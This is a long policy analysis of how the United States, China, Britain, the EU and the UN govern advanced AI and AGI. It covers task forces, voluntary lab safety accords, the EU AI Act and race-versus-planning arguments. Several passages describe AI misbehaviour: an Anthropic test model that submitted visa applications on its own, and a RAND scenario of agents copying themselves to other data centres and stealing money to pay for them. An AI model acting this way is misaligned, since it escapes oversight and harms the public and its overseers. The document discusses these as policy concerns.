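Congress had already ordered the director of the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. The order is in Section 6601 of the intelligence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which is Division F of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). According to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")*, a summary in the ETO AGORA database of AI laws, the director must identify vulnerabilities, work with outside organisations and keep the guidance up to date. Some of the guidance may be classified. The NSA's AI Security Center is responsible for the work, and Congress had given the center a basis in law a year earlier, as the legal publication Lawfare explains.

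The most valuable thing to steal is usually a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. A country that copied them could run the model without paying for the research or training, though it would still need the chips to run it. Section 6601 therefore matters a great deal if AGI would give its first owner a large military advantage, since a lead that a rival can steal may not last long. But the section produces guidance that applies mainly to the government, and private laboratories can ignore it. The June memorandum adds practical help, but only for companies that want it.

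A related House bill, H.R. 3919, comes closer to describing AGI. It would order the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook" for systems that would pose a grave threat if stolen. According to Congress Docket's summary, *To direct the Director of the National Security Agency to develop strategies*, the bill's "critical capabilities" include matching human experts in weapons science, hacking, persuasion or research, and being able to self-improve. A system with all of these would meet many people's definition of AGI. Listing the abilities separately let the drafters avoid arguing about the word, and it would let the NSA protect a system that had only one of them.

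The other intelligence provisions are about how the agencies use AI:

- Section 6602 provides for chief AI officers, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602 ("Artificial intelligence development and usage by intelligence community")*, and requires agencies to track how well their AI performs. It also calls for model contract terms that would reduce dependence on any one supplier's proprietary information, as WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) explains.
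- Section 6603 requires testing standards for publicly available models that agencies run on classified networks, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*.
- Section 6604 tells the agencies to remove software from the Chinese company DeepSeek from their systems, as Legis1, a site that follows legislation, reports.

Tech Policy Press' *The good bad and really weird AI provisions* calls this framework "threadbare" compared with the Biden White House's 2024 guidance, which listed specific risks that agencies had to reduce. Six months later the June memorandum cancelled that guidance, so the thinner statutory rules now matter more. Congress may soon expand the agencies' use of AI. ExecutiveGov reports that the House intelligence committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would greatly increase funding for access to frontier models for intelligence collection and cyber operations.

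### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

By September, the NSA, Commerce, the Pentagon and several White House offices all had some responsibility for the strongest models, and no one below the president was clearly in charge. On 29 September, the day of the order renaming AI, Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with the leaders of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord contains four commitments but no dates or penalties.

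Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and its three vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Trump said the Force would consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that he did not say what powers it would have.

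#### The charter and the 120 days

The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that this started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, which would end about 12 February 2027. The Pentagon's report under Section 1535 is due 12 days earlier, so the Force will have little time to use it. Michael is the most obvious link between the two groups because his post as under secretary for research gives him a seat on the Pentagon committee, while Clayton has none.

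At the same meeting, the Force asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on AI risk. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Its scope is much broader than the June order's hacking test and could bring loss of control into federal policy. The charter does not appear to be public, and attendees did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

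#### Who does what, and who disagrees

The Force's leaders have divided up the work. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. Michael is building a system for AI companies to warn the government early about hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Kupor told Curi that he would start by consulting the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries.

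The members also disagree about how much the government should do. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, have privately encouraged some oversight, including the voluntary model reviews. Michael and the investor David Sacks worry that regulation would slow development and reduce competition. This makes Michael an odd choice to build the reporting system, although companies may be more willing to report mistakes to someone they don't expect to punish them with new rules. Kupor, who doubts that fixed legislation could keep up with AI, said regulation might end up divided among several agencies.

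### What the Force has done since October

The Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders responded by warning all AI companies that late notification and inadequate fixes "will not be tolerated", Stan reports. They have not said what would happen to a company that ignored the warning. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", which implies that no court could enforce it.

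On 12 November, the Force discussed how to get operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-powered cyberattacks without fear of legal consequences, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). The problem was urgent because the law that supports sharing information about cyberattacks was due to expire in December, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*. Only Congress can renew that law, although the Force can ask companies to report attacks.

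Its most concrete result came on 3 December, when the six signatories agreed to dates for their promises. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets out the schedule:

| Date | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
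| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance, if possible |

The controls should help ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This voluntary pledge is the weakest of the instruments, but it covers one of the most serious risks, which is losing control of AI inside the companies. The June directives and Section 1535 largely left that problem out.

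The pledge sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies choose their own auditors, and the standards due in January are internal, so an auditor could approve a company for meeting a low standard that the company set itself. According to Curi, Kupor and other officials think that audits and reports to boards have serious consequences under securities law and can rival traditional oversight. This is partly plausible, because a company that misled investors about an audit could face lawsuits or penalties. But securities law is mainly about honesty towards investors, so a company that openly disclosed weak controls might face few legal consequences.

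### An intelligence chief in charge of AI policy

According to Defense One's summary of DiMolfetta (2026), *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, Clayton's appointment means that the head of the intelligence agencies now leads discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. The Congressional Research Service's *The Director of National Intelligence (DNI)* (2024) describes the director's usual job very differently, as directing 18 intelligence organisations, managing their shared budget and setting priorities for what they collect. The law requires the director to have "extensive national security expertise" but not knowledge of technology or regulation.

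There is a practical case for the choice. Much of the important evidence about the strongest models, including the hacking benchmark and intelligence on Chinese laboratories, is now secret, and Clayton can see it. The director's job also involves getting agencies with separate bosses to cooperate, which is roughly what the Force needs. Clayton's background may matter too. As a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, he has more experience regulating companies than most intelligence chiefs, which fits the administration's hope that boards and auditors will do much of the oversight.

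The drawbacks come mostly from the office Clayton holds. Intelligence agencies are secretive by habit, but the public needs to know how the government judges models that more than a billion people use. An intelligence chief will also tend to see AI as a contest with foreign powers and may pay less attention to jobs, consumers or competition between companies. The agencies Clayton oversees are also customers for these models, and the June memorandum directs them to get the newest ones "without delay", so he coordinates safety policy while under orders to speed up adoption.

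The other members reduce some of these problems, because Ferguson's agency protects consumers and Bessent has supported some oversight. Leading a task force doesn't give Clayton legal authority over a private company, so the intelligence agencies still don't regulate AI. If the president accepts the Force's recommendations in February, other agencies will have to use their own powers to carry them out, or Congress will have to grant new ones.

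## How China, Britain, the European Union and the United Nations treat AGI

Outside the United States, the term AGI rarely appears in law. Chinese leaders have endorsed a concept that English-language reports often translate as AGI. The European Union regulates "general-purpose" models, a similar-sounding term for models that are already on sale. Britain's government worries most about AI that improves itself. At the United Nations, a panel of experts has proposed an AGI convention, but no government appears to have taken it up.

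### The Chinese phrase that may mean AGI

Much of the argument about China's intentions depends on the meaning of the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng*. *Rengong zhineng* means artificial intelligence, and *tongyong* can mean either "general" or "general-purpose".

In late April 2023 the Politburo, a group of 24 senior officials from the Communist Party, the state and the army, published a meeting summary that called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, building an "innovation ecosystem" around it and preventing risks. Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, found that no earlier Politburo summary had promoted such systems and that China's 2017 AI plan had rarely mentioned them. The summary also seems to be the first statement attributed to Xi Jinping to use the phrase, according to ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy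 Renaissance*.

Translators have rendered the Politburo's phrase as AGI, "general artificial intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence". Jiang and Feng's South China Morning Post article, *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*, uses AGI. If the Politburo meant AGI, it had adopted OpenAI's stated goal, but it may instead have wanted Chinese companies to build versatile, general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, which had come out five months earlier.

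William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese science at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), consider it settled that the Chinese phrase means AGI. They told Kuo in an interview for The Diplomat that their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found that Chinese authors use the two terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese phrase. Hannas and Chang also traced the phrase to the researcher Pei Wang, who proposed it for the same idea that his colleague Ben Goertzel popularised in English as AGI.

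The state-run Economic Daily gives this reading some support. In a passage that Heide quotes, the newspaper said the Politburo's phrase refers to an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". This definition is demanding, since a chatbot can be versatile without being autonomous or creative, but it does not require the system to match human abilities.

The case for the weaker translation is that the Chinese words don't imply human-level ability. Chinese translations of the EU's AI Act often use the same phrase for "general-purpose AI", which does not mean AGI in that law. How scientists use the term is also limited evidence of what party officials meant.

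The phrase is probably broad enough that the Politburo's drafters never had to choose one meaning. Officials could support it whether they hoped for a machine that outperforms every scientist or for better factory software. The appearance of "AGI" in an English translation is therefore weak evidence of what the Politburo intended, and the programmes that followed are better evidence.

### What the Chinese programmes support

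Within weeks of the Politburo meeting, Beijing's city government published measures and an industry partnership plan for *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Heide describes four priorities. The city would pool and subsidise computing power, partly through a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business, and would draw on nearby provinces if it ran short. A data partnership with nine initial members would supply text and other training material. The city would also pay for research on algorithms and wanted independent non-profit groups to develop ways to evaluate models.

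Most of this would help any company training a large language model, but a government interested only in useful chatbots would have less reason to fund a few of the items. The research programme includes the theory of reasoning, software that acts on its own, and alternative routes to general AI in case large models are not enough. The city also wanted more work on "intent alignment", or getting an AI system to do what people intend.

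The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020, has support from the city and the Ministry of Science and Technology. In March 2023 its director, Zhu Songchun, proposed that China give AGI the status it once gave to "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the programme that produced its nuclear weapons and first satellite. Zhu made the proposal as a member of a national advisory body, so it reflects the view of a leading scientist and not necessarily government policy.

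The phrase has since appeared in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. The same translation problem led some English-speaking readers to take this as a declaration that China would build AGI. The mention still matters because officials' promotions often depend on how well they deliver the plan's priorities.

China's armed forces use their own terms. The 2019 defence white paper said "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon, and Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities in his report to the 2022 party congress. These aims cover drones, reconnaissance and help for commanders, none of which requires AGI.

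Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow binding rules on content and data. Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people also need a security assessment. These requirements depend on a service's influence on the public, so a very capable system that a laboratory or the army kept to itself would fall outside them.

### Whether Beijing is racing

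American officials often describe a race with China to AGI, but specialists disagree about whether China is taking part. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that AGI is a top-priority project within an increasingly centralised system of technology planning. It says success would close the gap with American companies and let the Chinese Communist Party shape how the systems behave, both in China and in the countries that buy them. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research*, a study of scientific papers, similarly found that many credible Chinese scholars take AGI seriously and work under a mandate to gain a "first mover advantage".

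The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the idea of a shared race powerful but misleading, because China's strategy puts long-term development first. Writing for Brookings in March 2026, Kyle Chan found that Chinese developers talk less about AGI as a turning point in history, apart from a few such as DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu. Chinese developers compete mainly on efficiency, getting people to use AI, and putting it into physical machines. Chan told a congressional committee the following month that China was "pursuing a different approach".

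Xi's own statements fit Chan's account better. In April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. The official summary, which CSET translated as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), has a headline urging self-reliance and a strong focus on applications. Xi also asked for new laws and for monitoring of AI's risks. An analyst in DigiChina's *Forum* on the session concluded that the government would rather spread computing power and data across the country than put its key resources behind "handpicked AGI champions".

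Both sides are partly right, because they use different evidence. The scientific papers and the Beijing institute show that the Chinese state pays for research aimed at AGI. To be in a race, the government would also have to concentrate money, chips and talent on reaching AGI first, at the expense of other goals. There is little public evidence that it is doing so. The companies prefer efficiency partly because American export controls limit the chips they can buy, and they might behave differently if they had more.

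China could have a secret AGI programme that public documents would not reveal. That possibility justifies a search by American intelligence agencies, but it is a weak reason for Congress to assume that such a programme exists. Some American analysis deliberately leaves this question aside. In an August 2026 report, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) assumes that AGI is imminent or already here and examines how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power. The report is useful for planning, but not for judging what Beijing is trying to build.

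### What Xi's visit to Washington produced

Xi paid a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes one item on AI. The two countries agreed to set up an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with a meeting in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Separately from the AI channel, their armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

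*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both the Chinese text and the White House's nearly identical version, which has "Super Intelligence (SI)" wherever the Chinese one has "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new name. The Chinese ministry did not use it, and neither version mentions AGI.

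Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz points out that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. This gap is bigger than it would be for nuclear weapons, because both governments know what a missile launch is and each controls its own missiles. An AI incident might begin inside a private company, and an American official could not warn Beijing about it until the company reported it. The Super Intelligence Force is still building its system for such reports.

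CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. The channel could help prevent escalation even if its rules are vague, because a phone number and a named official are useful in an emergency.

The two governments have not moved closer to agreement on rules since then. In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for China and the United States to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" and to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi repeated the call for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation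 as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Their dispute over chips and export controls also continued, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). It is unclear whether the AI Dialogue met in November as planned.

Xi's appeals put little constraint on China as long as nobody proposes a way to check compliance. But other governments can cite them to press Beijing to act, and Britain is now trying to do so.

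### Britain

Britain named AGI in national policy earlier than most countries. Its National AI Strategy of September 2021 said the government took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AGI whose aims differ from people's. Later British documents mostly use the term "frontier AI", as does the declaration that 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

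#### The AI Security Institute

The government set up its AI Safety Institute the same month to minimise surprise from rapid advances in AI. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its focus to serious risks, such as the use of AI in developing chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse. It no longer works on bias or freedom of speech. The institute tests the strongest models, often before their release, and studies whether people could lose control of them.

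This remit covers much of what people fear from AGI without depending on the term. But the institute is part of a government department and has no statutory powers of its own, so it cannot block a release or require a company to give it a model.

#### Defence strategy

British defence policy on AI is mostly about systems that the armed forces can use soon, and Britain has nothing like Section 1535. The Defence AI Strategy of 2022 aimed to make the forces "AI ready", and the Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for much faster adoption of AI and autonomous systems. The review's best-known project is a "digital targeting web", due in 2027, which would connect sensors, commanders and weapons so that one service can strike a target found by another.

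#### Burnham and the Manchester Compact

Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since made advanced AI a matter for the centre of government. In September 2026 he proposed using Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to negotiate a global AI agreement, with Britain as an "honest broker", according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026).

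Burnham made the case more urgently before a parliamentary committee on 30 November. Self-improving AI had "come a lot closer in recent months", Burnham said, as CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported. The government's announcement, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), describes a tipping point at which AI can improve itself without human direction and in ways that people may be unable to control. It proposes a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

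- People can make AI do what they want, tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The announcement never mentions AGI. Self-improvement is more practical to watch for than AGI, because a company can measure how much of its own research AI is doing. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports two such measures from a letter that the AI Security Institute sent to Burnham. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares, and Anthropic estimated that AI led 26% of its AI research and development. Each company chose how to calculate its own figure.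 A compact that relied on such numbers would need a common method and someone to check it.

The institute also told Burnham that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. It said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If that is right, no developer can yet show that it meets the first guardrail. Governments could still act on the other three, since a company can report incidents and admit inspectors before anyone solves the technical problem.

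At home, Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and the latest budget includes another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The government wants international agreement before it passes a law on AI itself, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The closest thing to binding rules is a cyber security bill that would cover data centres and require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill would not restrict what AI developers train.

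Putting diplomacy first is reasonable for Britain because it hosts few of the leading developers, and a British law would not stop an American or Chinese laboratory. But the G20 works by consensus, and Trump has rejected global regulation. If the talks fail, Britain will have gone a year with neither a treaty nor a law. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. That offer does not depend on the talks and may achieve more.

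### The European Union

The EU has the most detailed binding rules for powerful models. Its AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, regulates "general-purpose AI models", meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their products. The Act does not use the term AGI, and "general-purpose" is a much lower standard that many ordinary language models meet.

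The European Commission uses the term AGI when it writes about industry. In its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, the Commission expects the next generation of frontier models to bring a leap towards AGI, and gives this as a reason to build very large European data centres. The term has no legal effect in the EU so far.

#### Models with systemic risk

The Act imposes stricter duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The basic test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Because this is hard to judge, the Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the main threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite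 exceeding the threshold.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, which lets officials cover a small but very capable system. The criteria include how many people and businesses use the model, how easily it learns new tasks and how autonomously it can act.

Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply and names four risks that every developer should assess: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

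An AGI sold in Europe would almost certainly count as a model with systemic risk under the EU's AI Act, even if the EU had not agreed on what AGI is. But the Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the European market, and it leaves out research before that point. If a developer kept its best system in-house to speed up its own research, the Act might never cover that system, even though automated AI research is what worries Burnham.

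#### The exemption for defence

The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a government or a private contractor. The legal reason is that the EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Governments also did not want the EU to supervise their weapons.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. A company that sells the same system to armies and hospitals must still comply with the Act for the civilian version. If a police force later uses a military system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use. But a member state could build or buy a very powerful system for its armed forces alone and have no obligations to the Commission. National law and the law of war would still apply, but neither requires the kind of model testing that the Act does.

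### The United Nations

The fullest discussion of AGI connected with the UN comes from a panel of experts convened by the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly. The council is an association of former assembly presidents that is outside the UN's formal structure and cannot commit any government. Jerome Glenn, a futurist who leads the Millennium Project, led the panel, and its members included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the Chinese policy scholar Xue Lan.

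In a report published in May 2025, the panel warned that AGI could arrive within the decade. It distinguished AGI from existing AI partly by AGI's potential to take harmful actions beyond human oversight, but also expected large benefits for science and health. The panel asked the General Assembly to hold a special session on AGI and to consider an observatory to track progress, an international system for certifying safe AGI, a framework convention, and a study of whether the UN needs an AGI agency.

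No government appears to have responded formally to the report. Three months after it, the General Assembly created a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is due to meet in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Governments had been negotiating both bodies since 2024, so neither was a response to the AGI panel. The resolution that created them does not mention AGI and limits both to non-military AI.

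The scientific panel could do some of the observatory's work, since it is free to assess how close AI is to matching people, but it has no power to certify or inspect anything. In September 2025 the United States told the Security Council that it rejected all efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally, and in February 2026 it opposed the appointment of the panel's members. A convention on AGI would have little value without the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

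### How the four compare with the United States

| | AGI in official texts | What brings closer scrutiny | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | In Section 1535, without a definition | A secret hacking test, which developers can decline | Pentagon must plan for AGI |
| China | A phrase that may mean AGI | A public service's power to sway or mobilise people | Outside the rules for public services |
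| Britain | In the 2021 strategy; "frontier AI" and self-improvement since | Voluntary testing by the AI Security Institute | No AI statute, so no exemption |
| European Union | In an industrial plan but not in the AI Act | Capability, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Exempt if the use is exclusively military or for national security |
| United Nations | In an expert report but not in the 2025 resolution | None | Outside the remit of the new bodies |

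The United States is unusual in putting AGI into a defence statute, but the EU goes further in regulating models by capability. EU rules bind developers, while American and British officials depend on companies' cooperation. The EU did not need to define AGI because it compares each model with the best ones available. As a result, its strictest category includes models far weaker than AGI.

Defence is the largest gap in the binding rules. The EU and China impose duties on civilian developers but exempt their armed forces, while the United States orders its military to plan for AGI but imposes few duties on developers. A very powerful system that a government built for its own military could therefore avoid outside testing almost anywhere. Burnham's four published guardrails do not specify whether the Manchester Compact would apply to armed forces. The AI Security Institute's proposed standards,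 due to be published before the G20 meets in Miami this month, may give the first indication.

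## The case for a national security strategy built around AGI

Several influential American writers think governments should do much more about AGI than appoint a committee or test new models for hacking. Their modest claim is that governments should plan for AGI because it might arrive soon and leave officials little time to improvise. Section 1535 puts this claim into law. Their stronger claim is that the United States should race to build AGI before China does.

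One can accept the modest claim and reject the strong one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) plans for superintelligence in detail but argues that a race for it could end in war or human extinction.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Much of the argument goes back to Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems smarter than people. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of online essays. Aschenbrenner calculated that the computing power used to train leading models was roughly tripling each year, and that better algorithms were contributing about as much again. Together these made training about ten times as effective each year, or 10,000 times in four years. Aschenbrenner judged that four years of such progress had taken OpenAI's models from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school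 student, and that another jump of that size made AGI "strikingly plausible" by 2027.

After that, AI would speed up its own improvement. Hundreds of millions of copies of an AGI could work on AI research and might fit a decade of progress into a year or less. The rest of the argument depends on this step from AGI to superintelligence.

In the essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive in war as the American-led coalition's far better technology was in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. His reason is that billions of automated scientists would do decades of military research during the lead.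 Their research might even let the leading country find a rival's submarines and mobile missiles and destroy its nuclear weapons before it could fire them.

The analogy leaves out the step from designs to usable weapons. The coalition had already built its weapons and trained people to use them, whereas a superintelligence would begin with designs. Aschenbrenner answers that robot factories would build the weapons quickly, and that some attacks, such as hacking, don't need a factory.

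Aschenbrenner expected China to compete despite American limits on chip exports. China could make adequate chips itself, and in the previous decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. It could also steal the algorithms or a finished model, because American laboratories were badly protected.

On this view, a lead would also make the technology safer to build. A country could pause for six months to check that it still controlled its systems if it were two years ahead, but not if it were only two months ahead. Aschenbrenner doubted that a treaty would hold, because either side could gain so much by breaking it. He argued that the United States should first build a clear lead, then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for safety rules.

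Aschenbrenner's argument leads to *The Project*, his name for a government-led effort to build superintelligence that would be under way by 2027 or 2028. AI companies might work for the Pentagon under contract, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, with a few hundred researchers in a secure location. His best reason for involving the government, which has little to do with China, is that no chief executive should command superintelligence if it would be the most powerful weapon ever made. Democracies already have laws, courts and a chain of command for controlling such weapons.

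Kannegieter (2024) objected in Lawfare that the forecast rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The technical part of the forecast has held up fairly well so far. Aschenbrenner expected machines to outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026, and they do. The political part is behind schedule. Washington has obtained only voluntary tests and a nonbinding accord, and the leading laboratories still compete with each other.

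Aschenbrenner presented the Project more as a prediction than as a recommendation. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such predictions help bring about the dangerous world they describe. The worry is fair, since officials in Beijing can read them too. But governments would have reasons to compete even if nobody wrote about it. In the literature reviewed in MINT Research's *AI in War and by the Military*, the dominant view takes the competition as given.

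Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) pointed out that Aschenbrenner also invests in AI, so he may profit if others believe the forecast. This financial interest is a good reason to check the argument, but it does not refute it.

### The commission's Manhattan Project

The strong claim reached Congress five months later. All 12 members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000, voted for its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The first of the report's 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

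The commission's version of the Manhattan Project would work mainly by paying companies, whereas the original built the first atomic bombs in wartime secrecy. Congress would let the government sign broad, multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre firms. The Secretary of Defense would also give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the Pentagon's highest purchasing priority, so that suppliers had to fill those orders before any others.

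The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second half of this definition describes something close to superintelligence, so whoever ran the programme would need to know whether Congress was funding that or human-level systems.

Commissioners Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken discussed the proposal in an interview for Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). The case for it is straightforward if AGI would bring a decisive advantage and China is trying to get it first. But China's intentions are disputed. The recommendation also set no safety requirements and, as Tong noted in the Reuters report *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, included no specific investment strategy.

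Protecting such a project would also be difficult. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that data centres built from today's components could contain hidden Chinese devices, and that moving the supply chains to the United States would take years. Hendrycks and colleagues add that satellites could easily find the site and that many of the best researchers are Chinese citizens.

The idea still has support in military circles. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by Marine Corps University, calls for a "techno-eschatological war philosophy" to help the free world win the race and survive it. President Trump has not adopted the commission's proposal. His closest initiative is the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme that he launched in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project. However, its purpose is to speed up science with AI.

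### RAND's five problems

The modest claim needs much weaker assumptions. Mitre's 2025 testimony drew on a paper by Mitre and Joel Predd, a RAND colleague. The paper starts from the view that AGI is plausible and that its timing is very uncertain. Mitre asked senators what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million top programmers. Officials would need an answer whether or not anyone called the model AGI.

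The paper sets out five problems:

1. AGI might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon", in a phrase that The Washington Times (2025) quoted from the testimony. An example is a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot strike back in kind.
2. It might shift power between countries without any single weapon. If AI could do most office work, a country with many advanced chips might outproduce one with a much larger workforce.
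3. It might help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction. In 1995 Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise, killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with sarin on the Tokyo subway. A similar group with an expert AI adviser might be able to make a pathogen.
4. Artificial agents might act on their own. A system could copy itself to other data centres and steal the money to pay for them, much as North Korean hackers steal cryptocurrency.
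5. The pursuit of AGI might cause instability, even if nobody achieved it. Leaders might attack a rival because they wrongly believed it was about to succeed. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

Mitre has stressed that progress on one problem can make another worse. A crash programme to get the first wonder weapon would alarm rivals and increase instability. Publishing powerful models would spread their economic benefits more widely, but it would also help a future terrorist group like Aum Shinrikyo.

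*On the Geopolitics of AGI*, by Mitre and Predd, calls the threshold to AGI "potentially unknowable". This is less of a problem for contingency planning than for law, because plans can cover several possible futures at once. *AI National Security Scenarios*, the report of an expert workshop, recommends planning this way and includes AGI within five years among the possibilities.

The five problems are not a strategy, because they are not ranked by priority. Some of them could also arise without AGI. But they are still a useful list of emergencies for planners to prepare for.

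### Deterrence instead of a race

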